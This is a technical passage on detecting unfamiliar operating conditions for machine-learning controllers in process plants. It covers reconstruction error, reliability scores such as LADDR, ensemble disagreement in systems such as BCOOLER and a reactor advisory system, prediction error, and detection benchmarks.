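Another way to measure familiarity is to compress a state into fewer numbers, expand it again, and see how much it has changed. The size of the change is called the reconstruction error. The compression keeps patterns common in the training data, so a state that breaks those patterns comes back altered.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does this with straight lines. It finds the directions in which the records vary most and discards the others. The column needs only one direction, the line along which feed rate and temperature rise together. PCA reconstructs a state of 58 tonnes an hour and 119 °C exactly, because it lies on the line. It reconstructs the lighter feedstock's state, 58 tonnes an hour and 112 °C, as 51 tonnes an hour and 115.5 °C, the closest point on the line in standardized units. The squared error is 6.1. An autoencoder, a neural network trained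 to reproduce its own input through a narrow middle layer, can do the same for curved patterns.

A state can be far from the training data and still have no reconstruction error. At 66 tonnes an hour and 123 °C, the column is beyond every record but still on the line, so PCA reproduces this state exactly. T² detects it, with a score of 16.4. Process-monitoring systems often use reconstruction error and T² together for this reason.

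The table compares the measures on the column's different conditions. The last two columns treat the records as lying exactly on the line.

| State of the column | Range check | T² (limit 9.2) | Distance to nearest record | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 tonnes an hour, 119 °C: common state | Pass | 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 58 tonnes an hour, 112 °C: lighter feedstock or drifted thermometer | Pass | 123 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
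| 66 tonnes an hour, 123 °C: beyond the recorded range | Fail | 16.4 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 50 tonnes an hour, 115 °C: gap left by the vibrating pump | Pass | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 52 tonnes an hour, 116 °C: fouled trays | Pass | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

None of the measures detects the fouled trays or separates a lighter feedstock from a drifted thermometer.

Some of the earliest evidence that reconstruction error can track a controller's mistakes comes from driving. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau described a network at Carnegie Mellon University in 1992 that steered a test vehicle from 30-by-32-pixel camera images. He added a second set of outputs and trained the network to reproduce the image from its few internal units as well as steer. Those units learned to represent common features such as road edges and had little capacity for anything else.

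Pomerleau trained the network on a one-lane road and tested it on a quarter-mile stretch that widened to two lanes. At each point, he measured steering error as the difference between the network's steering and a person's. The correlation between steering error and reconstruction error was 0.92, and both rose when the road changed. The system used the reconstruction error to set the vehicle's speed and to choose between networks trained on different roads.

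The agreement is strong, but it comes from a short drive with one main change in conditions. Pomerleau attributed the method's effectiveness to the small number of internal units and the narrow range of training situations. A larger network might reproduce unfamiliar inputs well and so give no warning. He also noted the opposite risk, of unnecessary warnings, because the network has to represent every feature of the image, including ones that don't matter for steering. In a plant, reconstruction error could rise because of a measurement that has no effect on the controller's output.

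### Turning distance into a reliability score

Operators may find a distance in standard deviations hard to interpret. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, convert distance into a score between 0 and 1. Their method, from North Carolina State University and Idaho National Laboratory, is LADDR (Laplacian distributed decay for reliability). It defines the relative reliability of a prediction as

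L = exp(−2D), where D = √((x′ − x)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x′ − x)).

Here x′ is the present state and x is the nearest training point. D resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but instead of the data's covariance, V contains a scale that engineers choose for each input. At a training point, D is zero and L is 1, and L decays towards zero as D increases. Despite its name, L is not the probability that the prediction is right.

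Engineers set the scales by choosing an *extrapolation diameter*, γ, for each input. This is the width of the zone around a training point within which L stays above 20%. If γ is 0.36 and the training point is at 0.5, L should be 20% at 0.32 and 0.68. Each further radius (half of γ) multiplies L by 0.2. If the column's engineers choose diameters of 4 tonnes an hour and 2 °C, the nearest record to the middle of the pump's gap is one radius away in each measurement. The straight-line distance is √2 radii, so L is 0.2^√2, about 10%. For the lighter feedstock, L is below 0.1%.

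The paper's printed formula for V does not produce these values. It gives V = (γ/2)² / (ln 0.2)², which makes D equal to 1.61 at one radius and exp(−2D) equal to 4% instead of 20%. The correct formula is V = γ² / (ln 0.2)², which is larger by a factor of 4. A detector built from the printed formula would reach 20% at half the intended distance. The error does not necessarily affect the paper's test results, because Chen and colleagues tuned the diameters to the data, and a constant factor would only change what the tuned values mean.

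The system accepts a prediction if L is above a cut-off and rejects it otherwise. Chen and colleagues judge the cut-off and diameters with two measures. *Degradation* is the share of correct predictions that the system rejects. *Peril* is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Larger diameters generally lower degradation and raise peril, since the system accepts more predictions, both correct and wrong. A third measure, *ineptitude*, is the share of all predictions that the system handles wrongly.

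The test case was a network that predicts the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel in a nuclear reactor. This temperature is hard to measure directly, so the network estimates it from the coolant flow and the temperature in the upper plenum, the space above the core. The data came from a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor-II, in which two pumps push liquid sodium through the core. In each run, one pump slows down and an automated system recommends speeding up the other. A prediction within 10 °C of the simulated temperature counted as correct.

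Chen and colleagues deliberately used an inaccurate network so that LADDR would have errors to detect. They also included the network's predicted temperature as a third input to the distance calculation, so a prediction unlike those in the training data lowers L even if the flow and plenum temperature are close to values in the training data.

When the diameters were tuned on the training data, minimising peril reduced it to 0 but left degradation at 10.5%, while minimising degradation reduced it to 0 but left peril at 11.6%. The two settings differed only in the diameter for the predicted fuel temperature, which was 0.064 on a normalized scale when minimising peril and 0.113 when minimising degradation.

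The researchers then tested LADDR with a cut-off of 0.5 on two sets. In the familiar set, the failing pump slowed to between 51.6% and 100% of its normal speed, as in the training runs. In the new set, it slowed to between 0% and 38.7%, a range the training data did not include.

| Result | Familiar pump speeds | New pump speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
| Correct predictions rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
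| Wrong predictions rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 635 | 400 |
| Degradation | 6.3% | 35.5% |
| Peril | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Ineptitude | 8.0% | 28.8% |

LADDR worked well as a filter. About 27% of the network's predictions in the new set were wrong, but only 5.5% of the accepted ones were. However, the system rejected half of all predictions, and 52% of those were correct, so an operator who took each rejection as a sign of a bad prediction would have been wrong slightly more than half the time.

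Unfamiliar conditions can greatly increase rejections without causing many more errors. The network was wrong 24% of the time at familiar pump speeds and 27% at new ones, but LADDR's rejection rate nearly doubled, from 26% to 50%. LADDR was responding mainly to the change in conditions.

Part of LADDR's success probably comes from including the predicted temperature. Near a training point, this effectively compares the network's answer with a known correct one, which works well for catching a poor network's errors. A well-trained network would make few errors near training points, and its remaining errors would tend to be where no correct answer is known. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on three-dimensional data, and it applies only to models without memory of earlier inputs.

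### Camera sensors

Some plants could replace an operator's visual judgement with a camera and a neural network, for example to monitor flare smoke or the flow of polymer through an extruder. The network converts each image into a measurement for the control loop. Even a 128 by 128 greyscale image has 16,384 pixel values, so comparing raw pixels with recorded images is rarely useful. A separate autoencoder can compress the images, but it may react to changes that have little effect on the network's measurement.

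*SAFE-OCC* (Pulsipher, Coutinho and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the sensor network's own internal features. The early layers of an image network respond to simple patterns such as edges, and the later layers respond to more complex shapes. SAFE-OCC reduces each pattern's response across the image to a single number, standardizes these numbers, and uses a one-class support vector machine to fit a boundary around the training images' values. An image outside the boundary counts as novel. The support vector machine adds up bumps as a kernel density estimate does, but places them only on selected training points.

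The researchers, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and ExxonMobil, tested this on simulated images of a swinging pendulum. They trained seven sensors, one on clean images only and each of the others on clean images plus one type of disturbance, such as blur, fog or splatter. A detector using the last layer flagged all the splattered images as novel for every sensor not trained on splatter, but only 0 to about 10% of the blurred images for sensors not trained on blur. A detector using the first layer flagged nearly all the blurred images for most of the sensors not trained on blur.

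Missing the blur was a fairly minor failure, at least for the sensor trained only on clean images. Blur raised its average error from 0.024 to 0.165, while splatter raised it to 0.890. Missing camera shifts was more harmful, because they raised the average error of the sensor trained on partly blocked images from 0.060 to 0.958. The first-layer detector caught 12% of the shifted images and the last-layer detector caught 38%, so together they caught at most half.

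Some of the blocked training images hid the pendulum completely. Pulsipher and colleagues suggest that training on these images is why the same sensor detected blur poorly, and they recommend leaving such images out. A detector trained on readings that carry no useful information learns to treat them as normal.

In a second simulation, a controller balanced a pole on a moving cart using the camera's estimate of the pole's angle. The sensor had trained on foggy images, so when fog appeared, the controller kept the pole upright and the novelty score stayed normal. When splatter or a blockage appeared, the score crossed its threshold, but nothing in the simulation acted on the warning and the pole soon fell.

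SAFE-OCC, like other detectors that use internal features, can miss changes in anything the network has learned to ignore, so a plant could also check the raw measurements.

### Defects in the recorded data

All of these measures assume that the historian accurately records the conditions the controller trained on, but compression can make the record inaccurate. To save space, many historians store a new value only when a reading has moved by more than a set amount, and fill in the rest with straight lines when someone retrieves the data. *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond* (Legrande and McCloud, 2025) reports that compression at Big West Oil's refinery would have prevented the models from learning relationships between measurements. The team had to change how it stored data before the project could continue.

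Compression can make a detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. Suppose it halves the recorded scatter around the column's line. The live readings still have their full scatter, so a reading whose distance from the line would have added 4 to T² now adds 16, enough to exceed the limit of 9.2 during normal operation. Compression can also make the detector treat unfamiliar states as familiar. If the feed rate jumps while the temperature lags, and the historian joins the stored points with straight lines, the retrieved data contain combinations that never occurred.

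Missing values cause a similar problem. Keeler and colleagues give the example of a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, where one of these values is missing half the time. Discarding every incomplete record loses half the data, although more than 90% of the information is still there. Any state in which a sensor tends to fail could then disappear from the records. The alternative is to fill the gaps by holding the last value or estimating the missing one from the others. Estimated values follow the usual patterns by design, so an unusual state can look ordinary just when a sensor has failed. The patent's method therefore attaches an uncertainty to each filled value and passes it on with the data.

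Legrande and McCloud warn that a model cannot learn the full range of relationships if setpoints stay constant throughout a unit's history, and they recommend many years of data from different operating modes and feedstocks. A constant setpoint also distorts T². Suppose the column's pressure has stayed at 1.50 bar for three years, with a standard deviation of 0.005 bar. A change to 1.55 bar is then ten standard deviations and, if pressure varies independently of the other readings, adds 100 to T². The score correctly shows that the historian has no data at that pressure, but not whether the change matters to the controller.

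Even in a familiar state, the controller may choose an action that nobody has tried. At 55 tonnes of feed an hour and 117.5 °C, the column's operators have always used about 44 tonnes of reflux an hour. If the controller proposes 50, a detector that checks only feed rate and temperature will give no warning. Including the proposed setpoint in the distance or density calculation would let the detector flag the unusual action.

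Records from before an equipment change make coverage look better than it is. If the plant replaced the column's trays six months ago, only about 260,000 of its 1.6 million records describe the present equipment. Deleting the older records makes the estimate more accurate, but it also removes all data for half the seasons and most of the feedstocks the column has processed. Engineers could keep two coverage scores, one for the whole history and one for the period since the last major change.

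While the controller runs, the historian records new plant states. If engineers refit the detector on this recent data without retraining the controller, the detector will classify those states as familiar even though the controller never trained on them. The detector's reference data should stay the same as the controller's training data until engineers retrain both models.

The number of measurements also limits coverage. If engineers divide each measurement's range into ten parts, two measurements give 100 cells and ten give 10 billion. The column's 1.6 million records could then fill at most 0.016% of the cells. Plant measurements move together, so the plant visits only a small fraction of the cells, and PCA can make use of these correlations. But a score that combines many measurements can still miss a problem in one of them. With 20 uncorrelated Gaussian measurements, the 99% limit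 on T² is 37.6, and normal readings average 20. If one measurement is 4 standard deviations from its average, which should happen about once in 16,000 readings, it contributes 16 and the other 19 together contribute about 19. The total of about 35 is below the limit, although a range check on that measurement might well have caught the problem.

A policy trained in a simulator, as at the Fadhili gas plant, learns from simulated runs rather than from the historian. A density estimate fitted to those runs shows which conditions the policy was trained on, while one fitted to the historian shows where engineers could have checked the simulator against the plant. The two estimates can differ. If the simulation includes thousands of runs at 58 tonnes an hour and 112 °C, a detector fitted to those runs will classify the lighter feedstock as in-distribution, even though no measurement from the real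 column has confirmed the simulator's behaviour under those conditions.

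## Ensemble disagreement and prediction error

Ensemble disagreement tests what the controller does with the plant's readings more directly than coverage and density scores, which only compare those readings with the plant's records. Engineers train several networks for the same task, give each one the current readings and compare the outputs. The outputs should be close together where the training data determine the answer and can differ where the data leave it open, so a wide spread is a reason to distrust all the networks.

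For an optimizer, each network in the ensemble predicts what the plant will do next. For a policy, each network proposes a setpoint.

### How networks trained on the same data differ

Training starts from random weights and takes the records in random order, so two networks with the same design and data finish with different weights. Suppose one network for the column learns the reflux formula based on feed rate and another learns the formula based on temperature. They agree on every state in the records, but for the lighter feedstock one outputs 46.4 tonnes an hour and the other 35.2. The gap of 11.2 tonnes an hour shows that neither network is reliable there.

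Engineers can make the networks in an ensemble more varied by drawing their starting weights from different random distributions. In *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins for autonomous control*, Wang, Dinh and Lin (2023) used five distributions for ten networks, with two networks for each distribution.

Networks can also learn to estimate the noise in the process. Each one then outputs two numbers, a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises the average of

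½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²,

where y is the recorded value. A larger σ² reduces the penalty for an error but increases the logarithm, and the best compromise is to set σ² to the average squared error. A network whose predictions typically miss by 0.5 °C therefore learns a variance of about 0.25.

For M networks, the total variance of the prediction splits into two parts:

σ²_total = [(1/M) Σ μ_m² − μ̄²] + (1/M) Σ σ_m².

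Here μ_m and σ_m² are the outputs of network m, and μ̄ is the average of the means. The part in square brackets is the variance of the means, which measures how much the networks disagree and estimates epistemic uncertainty. The other part is the average predicted noise, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose five networks predict the temperature near the top of the column ten minutes ahead. This temperature normally stays around 80 °C, and each network predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The table gives three sets of predictions.

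| Predictions (°C) | Mean | Spread of the means | Total, including noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.1, 80.3, 79.9, 80.2, 80.0 | 80.1 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 78, 84, 81, 87, 80 | 82.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 82.0, 82.1, 81.9, 82.0, 82.0 | 82.0 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The top row shows the predictions an operator would hope for in familiar conditions. Those in the middle row differ by up to 9 °C, so a limit of 1 °C on the spread would produce a warning. Engineers should apply that limit to the spread of the means, not to the total. If the networks predicted 80.1, 80.3, 79.9, 80.2 and 80.0 °C but estimated the noise at 3.2 °C, the total would also be 3.2 °C, even though the networks agreed and the only problem was a noisy process.

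The predictions in the bottom row have the smallest spread. If the condenser is losing its cooling water and the temperature actually reaches 95 °C, all five networks are wrong by about 13 °C, and the ensemble gives no warning.

### Why networks agree on a wrong answer

One cause is that the networks share their data. If operators have always intervened before the top temperature passed 82 °C, no record shows what happens when nobody intervenes. All five networks learn that the temperature settles at or below 82 °C, and shuffling the records does not change that. An ensemble also misses the column's fouled trays because its networks, trained on the same data, agree closely on how the column used to behave.

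Sharing a design can also make the networks agree, even when the data leave the answer open. Suppose each network is a simple linear formula and training adds a penalty on large weights, a common precaution against fitting noise. In the column's records, the standardized feed rate and temperature carry the same information, and the penalty is lowest when the formula divides the weight evenly between them. Every network therefore learns the same even split, whatever its starting weights. For the lighter feedstock, they all output 40.8 tonnes of reflux an hour when the feed needs 46.4. Deep networks can differ more, but the same penalty still pushes them towards similar answers.

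A third cause is saturation. Engineers often pass a network's final output through an S-shaped curve to keep it within a permitted range. If they set the top of the range at 82 °C, the highest temperature on record, no network can predict 95 °C, and all of them output about 82 °C when their inputs push them towards the limit. Saturation can also occur inside the networks. Once their tanh units reach the flat ends of the curve, the outputs and the spread between them stop changing. Far from the training data, outputs also tend to drift towards a constant, which has a similar effect if the constant is the same for every network.

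Disagreement can therefore shrink as conditions become more unfamiliar. Feng (2022) observed this with factory data in *A cGAN Ensemble-based Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Model for Offline Model-based Optimization*. The data covered 19,760 worm gears, with three measurements of the surroundings, four machine settings and seven quality measurements for each. Feng trained five conditional generative adversarial networks (cGANs) to generate samples of the possible quality measurements from the other seven values, then replaced some of those seven inputs with random values to imitate unfamiliar conditions. Disagreement among the five networks rose until three inputs were random, then fell as more became random. The spread of each network's predictions kept growing.

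Feng conjectures that networks disagree less when each one is already very uncertain. Feng's measure of disagreement, the squared Hellinger distance, may contribute to this effect. It measures how little two distributions overlap, from 0 for identical ones to 1 for no overlap. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres d apart, it is 1 − exp(−d²/(8σ²)). If the centres are 4 units apart and σ is 1, the distance is 0.86. If σ grows to 10 and the centres stay where they are, the distance falls to 0.02. A detector based only on the spread of the means would give the same output in both cases.

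Neither signal was sufficient alone. When Feng randomized only the machine settings, disagreement separated the altered inputs easily but predicted width did not. When all seven inputs were random, only predicted width separated them. Feng's optimizer therefore rejects any input whose predicted width exceeds a limit and, below that limit, penalizes disagreement. Feng reports a 9% increase in the rate of acceptable gears on the production line that used the optimizer's settings. Random inputs only crudely imitate a plant in an unfamiliar state, because real measurements still obey physical laws, but they show that a low disagreement score does not prove that conditions are familiar.

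### Committees of models in industrial patents

Industrial designs have used ensemble disagreement since at least the 1990s. The European Patent Office's *Method for detecting a faulty prediction in a neural process control* (2000) describes an invention first filed in Germany in August 1995. Five neural models of a process each receive four sensor signals. A common stage combines their outputs and passes the result to the regulator. It also calculates how far the outputs vary around their average and sets off an alarm if the variation exceeds a limit. As the table suggests, this design would set off an alarm for the column temperatures in the middle row but not for those in the bottom row.

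*Method for implementing indirect controller* (Lefebvre and Kohn, 2007) uses disagreement between models as an automatic switch. The patent, for the American company NeuCo, dates back to a 2003 application and gives the example of a fossil-fuel furnace, which changes as soot builds up. A "committee" of perhaps ten models advises the controller. The models can have different designs, such as neural networks and equations evolved by a genetic algorithm, which should reduce the errors that come from a shared design.

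Before each control move, every model in the committee computes its own best settings and predicts the operating point they would produce. The system fits a confidence interval around these results and divides the full range of the objective by the interval's width to get a confidence ratio. For example, if the column's objective is steam use, which varies over a range of 10 tonnes an hour, an interval 1 tonne wide gives a ratio of 10, and one 5 tonnes wide gives a ratio of 2. If the ratio meets a threshold, the controller averages the proposed settings and applies them. Otherwise, a direct controller, which does not use the models, takes over.

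The direct controller then deliberately keeps the plant in or near the region where the committee disagreed, unless that would violate a priority such as safety or emissions, and the models retrain on the new data. Control returns to the committee once the ratio exceeds the threshold. This sensibly fills a gap in the records, but it prolongs operation in the conditions that caused the switch. Lefebvre and Kohn describe no warning to an operator. They consider human control too variable to optimize a complex plant and less likely to keep the plant where the models need data.

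### Disagreement inside a working controller

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of an ensemble in a live controller. It describes BCOOLER, which DeepMind and Google developed from an algorithm for cooling Google's data centres. They tested it with Trane, a supplier of building controls, on two chiller plants, which cool the water that air-conditions large buildings. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

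BCOOLER chooses 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. Its ensemble has ten networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights and with the data in different orders. For any proposed settings, each network predicts energy use and 24 measurements subject to constraints over the next 15 minutes.

At each step, the controller generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the fixed limits on its actions. It then uses the ensemble to remove those likely to violate a limit on the plant's measurements. For an upper limit u, a combination survives only if

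μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ the standard deviation among them and α a constant, which Luo and colleagues set to 1. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 45 °F and two combinations both have an average prediction of 44.5. If the networks' spread is 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, the adjusted values are 44.7 and 45.3, and only the combination with the smaller spread survives. Disagreement in effect tightens the constraint.

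The controller then chooses from the surviving combinations. In 95% of steps, it adds the spread to the predicted energy use and picks the lowest total. In the other 5%, it explores, choosing at random but favouring combinations with a low value of predicted energy *minus* the spread. Suppose one combination has a predicted power use of 300 kW with a spread of 5, and another has 295 kW with a spread of 20. Normally the controller compares 305 with 315 and picks the first. When exploring, it compares 295 with 275 and is more likely to pick the second. Exploring provides training data about settings on which the networks disagree, and BCOOLER retrains every day.

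An operator's warning based on the same spread would need to account for this exploration. About one step in 20 is chosen to favour disagreement, so the spread could rise even when nothing is wrong.

Luo and colleagues alternated BCOOLER with Trane's rule-based controller daily for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it met its constraints about as often as Trane's controller did. This evidence is stronger than most in the field because it comes from live tests against a controller that engineers had recently tuned. It doesn't show how much the ensemble contributed, because the team had no time to test versions without it.

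Shared data was also a problem in this project. The historical records came from the rule-based controller, which had held many settings constant. Luo and colleagues found that their models often did not use the settings, yet predicted the historical data well. The networks in an ensemble trained this way could agree on the effect of a new setting only because they all predicted no effect. Ordinary error statistics did not reveal the fault, which the team found by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. To correct it, they reduced the inputs to those that mattered and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

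Operators had an on/off switch for BCOOLER, but the paper does not describe any display of the ensemble's spread. The spread affected them only through the controller's choices. BCOOLER automatically returned control to the rule-based controller if it violated a constraint by too much or found no acceptable settings, and Trane then had to switch it on again by hand. A wide spread removes candidate settings, so strong disagreement could cause a handover without anyone learning why.

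### Choosing a threshold for a reactor advisory system

A warning needs a threshold on the spread itself, which BCOOLER does not. Wang and colleagues studied how to choose one for the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), which recommends actions to nuclear reactor operators. As in the test of LADDR, they simulated pump failures in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II and used a network to estimate the peak fuel temperature.

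They called a prediction "covered" if its error was below a tolerance, regardless of the plant's state. Their test therefore measures whether disagreement identifies inaccurate predictions, not whether it identifies unfamiliar states. They counted covered predictions as positives, so a "false positive" in their tables is a missed warning.

In their first case, Wang and colleagues used a simple network and two substitutes for a full ensemble that need less computation. Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network many times, here 10,000, switching off a random tenth of its internal units each time, and measures the spread of the results. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds noise to the training steps and keeps many versions of the network, here 1,000. For both methods, they set the limit on the spread at the value that 99% of the training points fell below, and set the error tolerance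 the same way.

Across the three evaluation sets combined, dropout missed 125 of 6,376 inaccurate predictions (2%), and 197 of its 6,448 warnings were needless. The Langevin method also missed 2% and gave 54 needless warnings.

The high overall score came from accidents that differed clearly from the training data. Detection was weaker in the one set of three where the simulated accidents closely resembled those in the training data. In that set, dropout flagged none of its 79 inaccurate predictions, and all five of its warnings were false alarms. The Langevin method flagged 57 of its 161 inaccurate predictions. The errors that dropout missed were all below 5 °C, so they may not have mattered much.

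The second case used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence of past readings, and a wider variety of accidents. Wang and colleagues compared the Langevin method with two ensembles of ten networks, one trained only on squared error and the other also trained to predict noise. Thresholds from the training data worked less well here, so the team tuned both the error tolerance and the limit on the spread, giving a missed warning three times the weight of a needless one.

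| Method and thresholds | Inaccurate predictions missed | Warnings that were needless |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error ensemble, from training data | 479 of 7,474 | 948 of 7,943 |
| Squared-error ensemble, tuned | 163 of 5,766 | 68 of 5,671 |
| Noise-predicting ensemble, from training data | 978 of 8,129 | 459 of 7,610 |
| Noise-predicting ensemble, tuned | 3 of 5,805 | 86 of 5,888 |
| Langevin method, from training data | 909 of 7,904 | 592 of 7,587 |
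| Langevin method, tuned | 219 of 6,690 | 856 of 7,327 |

The tuned noise-predicting ensemble had almost perfect test results, but the tuning appears to have used the same 14 simulated accidents as the test. The ensemble would probably perform worse on new accidents.

Part of the change also came from redefining what counted as an error. When Wang and colleagues set the tolerance for the noise-predicting ensemble at 1.5 °C and left the limit on the spread alone, the detector gave the same 7,610 warnings as before, but missed warnings fell from 978 to 0 and needless ones rose from 459 to 1,805. A claimed miss rate therefore means little until someone has decided how large an error matters to the plant.

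Most of the needless warnings disappeared only when the researchers raised the limit on the spread far above any spread seen on the training data. The networks had all fitted the same training points closely, so their predictions agreed much better there than on new points they could still predict accurately. A limit based on training data was therefore too strict. Wang and colleagues advise caution with such high limits, since the spread on training data may be the best available guide to normal uncertainty. Recorded data not used in training would give a fairer baseline, if enough is available to set some aside.

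### Comparing the forecast with the plant

When all the networks agree on a wrong forecast, the plant itself eventually provides the correction. Prediction error is the difference between what a model forecast and what the plant then did:

e = |x_{t+1} − f(x_t, u_t)|.

The ensemble predicted that the column's top temperature would be 82 °C in ten minutes, but it reached 95 °C. The 13 °C error is 26 times the expected noise of 0.5 °C, so almost any threshold would catch it. However, the full error is visible only after the ten minutes have passed.

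Prediction error can detect changes in the plant's dynamics even when the readings still resemble the training data, as can happen when the column's trays foul. When the controller raises reflux, the fouled column responds differently from the forecast. Lefebvre and Kohn's patent includes such a check alongside the confidence ratio. The check measures the model's recent errors near the current operating point, and the system switches to the direct controller if they grow too large. A trained policy makes no forecast, so its engineers would need to run a separate model for the comparison.

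Gradual changes are harder to detect because each forecast starts from the latest measurements. If deposits raise a temperature by 0.5 °C a week, they add only about 0.0005 °C to each ten-minute forecast error. Averaging errors over days, or forecasting further ahead, makes the change easier to see. Daily retraining can hide it, because the model adapts to the deposits as they build up. Luo and colleagues report that fouling reduces a chiller's efficiency over months and that cleaning restores it at once. A monitor based on their daily retrained model would probably detect the cleaning but not the fouling. Engineers could avoid this by keeping an older model for comparison.

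An accurate forecast does not show that the setpoint is good. Suppose the controller has set the column's reflux too low for the lighter feedstock, and the column has settled and is steadily making off-specification product. A model that forecasts no change for the next ten minutes will be right every time.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) combine prediction error with an ensemble in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. They score each step from one state to the next, aiming to detect both unfamiliar states and familiar states in which the environment now behaves differently. Five conditional variational autoencoders reconstruct the new state using the previous state as context, and the detector warns only if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold for all five. Because the score depends on the new state, the detector cannot assess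 an action in advance.

The researchers tested the detector on four simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and ran 2,000 episodes of each. They left half the episodes unchanged, altered physical parameters such as gravity or mass in a quarter, and added random disturbances to the controller's actions in the remaining quarter. On the usual scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the detector scored between 0.70 and 0.86 for altered parameters and between 0.76 and 0.81 for disturbed actions. These scores are well above chance, but the detector would still miss changes or warn needlessly at many steps. Detection could be easier or harder in chemical plants, which respond more slowly and have hidden disturbances.

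Prashant and colleagues set the threshold from reconstruction errors on normal steps and state that it guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ, where δ is a number the user chooses. But normal steps can only establish how often normal steps exceed the threshold, so extending the guarantee in the paper's title to unfamiliar steps requires assuming that their errors are at least as large. With a single network and δ = 0.05, the threshold is so low that about 95% of normal steps exceed it and trigger needless warnings. Requiring the errors of all five networks to exceed it reduces these warnings, but then one low error is enough to suppress a correct warning.

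Prashant and colleagues also found that scoring the change over two steps instead of one made detection more accurate but took longer. A plant faces the same trade-off with any forecast. On the column, a one-minute forecast can be checked early, but the effect of a wrong reflux setpoint may still be smaller than the noise. With a thirty-minute forecast, the effect is obvious, but by then the column has spent half an hour at that setpoint.

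## How well the signals detect trouble in tests

Researchers usually test a detector by running a controller in a simulator, introducing a disturbance at a known moment, and checking whether the OOD score rises. How well the detector appears to perform depends heavily on how they summarise the scores, and the most common summary doesn't account for how rare trouble is.

### Measures of detection

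Suppose the column runs for a week, or 10,080 minutes, and its controller is in trouble for 60 of them. A detector computes one score a minute. At one threshold, it warns in 30 of the 60 troubled minutes and in about 100 of the 10,020 normal ones. Its *detection rate* (or recall) is 50% and its *false-positive rate* is 1%. If engineers lower the threshold until the detector warns in 57 of the troubled minutes, it also warns in about 2,500 of the normal ones. The detection rate rises to 95% and the false-positive rate to 25%.

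To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under this receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen troubled minute scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the column detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width in normal and troubled minutes, both settings above correspond to an AUROC of 0.95.

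About three-quarters of the warnings at the higher threshold are false, as are nearly all of those at the lower one. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it pairs one minute of trouble with one normal minute, as though the two were equally common.

The AUPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) does take rarity into account, so its value depends on the share of troubled minutes in the test. The curve plots the share of warnings that are correct against the detection rate. A detector with random scores gets about 0.5 if half the minutes are troubled and about 0.006 in the column's week, so an AUPRC from a balanced test does not apply to a plant where trouble is rare.

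*Detection delay* is the time from the start of a disturbance to the first warning. It depends on the warning threshold, and a detector that ranks troubled moments above normal ones can still warn late. Researchers often record a missed disturbance as a delay lasting until the end of the run, so an average delay combines late warnings with missed disturbances.

### Two earlier benchmarks

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compares ensembles with two methods that randomly switch off parts of a single network. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained policies to balance a pole on a cart, control a pendulum and play the video game Pong. They changed physical parameters such as gravity and mass by factors of up to 20 in the first two tasks and corrupted the images in the third. They kept only the altered versions in which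 the policy failed.

They concluded that ensembles worked best overall, partly because their results varied least between trials. The best scores favor ensembles less clearly. On the cart and pole, the ensemble's best score was 0.993, but one single-network method reached 0.992. On the pendulum, the ensemble's best was only 0.619, against 0.727 for Monte Carlo dropout. Each figure is a method's best result among many altered versions, which makes all the methods look better than they would on a typical disturbance.

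In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier tests left out a common kind of fault, in which errors persist from one reading to the next. Dirt on a camera lens causes such errors, as does a drifting thermometer in a plant. Many of the tests had instead used noise that was independent at each step, or a fixed change such as stronger gravity.

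One study trained policies with ordinary random noise and then, partway through a run, made each noise value depend on an earlier one. The leading detector of the time, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), compares an ensemble's forecasts with what happens next. Its average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the underlying state, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. One-step forecasts are poorly suited to detecting this fault because each error looks ordinary on its own.

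Nasvytis and colleagues proposed DEXTER, which computes statistics such as peaks and correlations over the last ten steps of each measurement and scores how unusual they are. It had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 18 tests with noisy observations, with values from 0.60 to 0.99.

PEDM did better on severe versions of the more conventional disturbances to the cart and pole, scoring between 0.90 and 1.0 against DEXTER's 0.55 to 0.71. DEXTER usually did better on minor ones. One exception was a small constant offset to the controller's actions, where PEDM had the higher AUROC, 0.82 against 0.76. A higher AUROC did not mean a shorter delay in this case, because the version of PEDM that accumulates scores to trigger an alarm never did so in the 200 steps, while DEXTER's triggered one after 44 steps on average.

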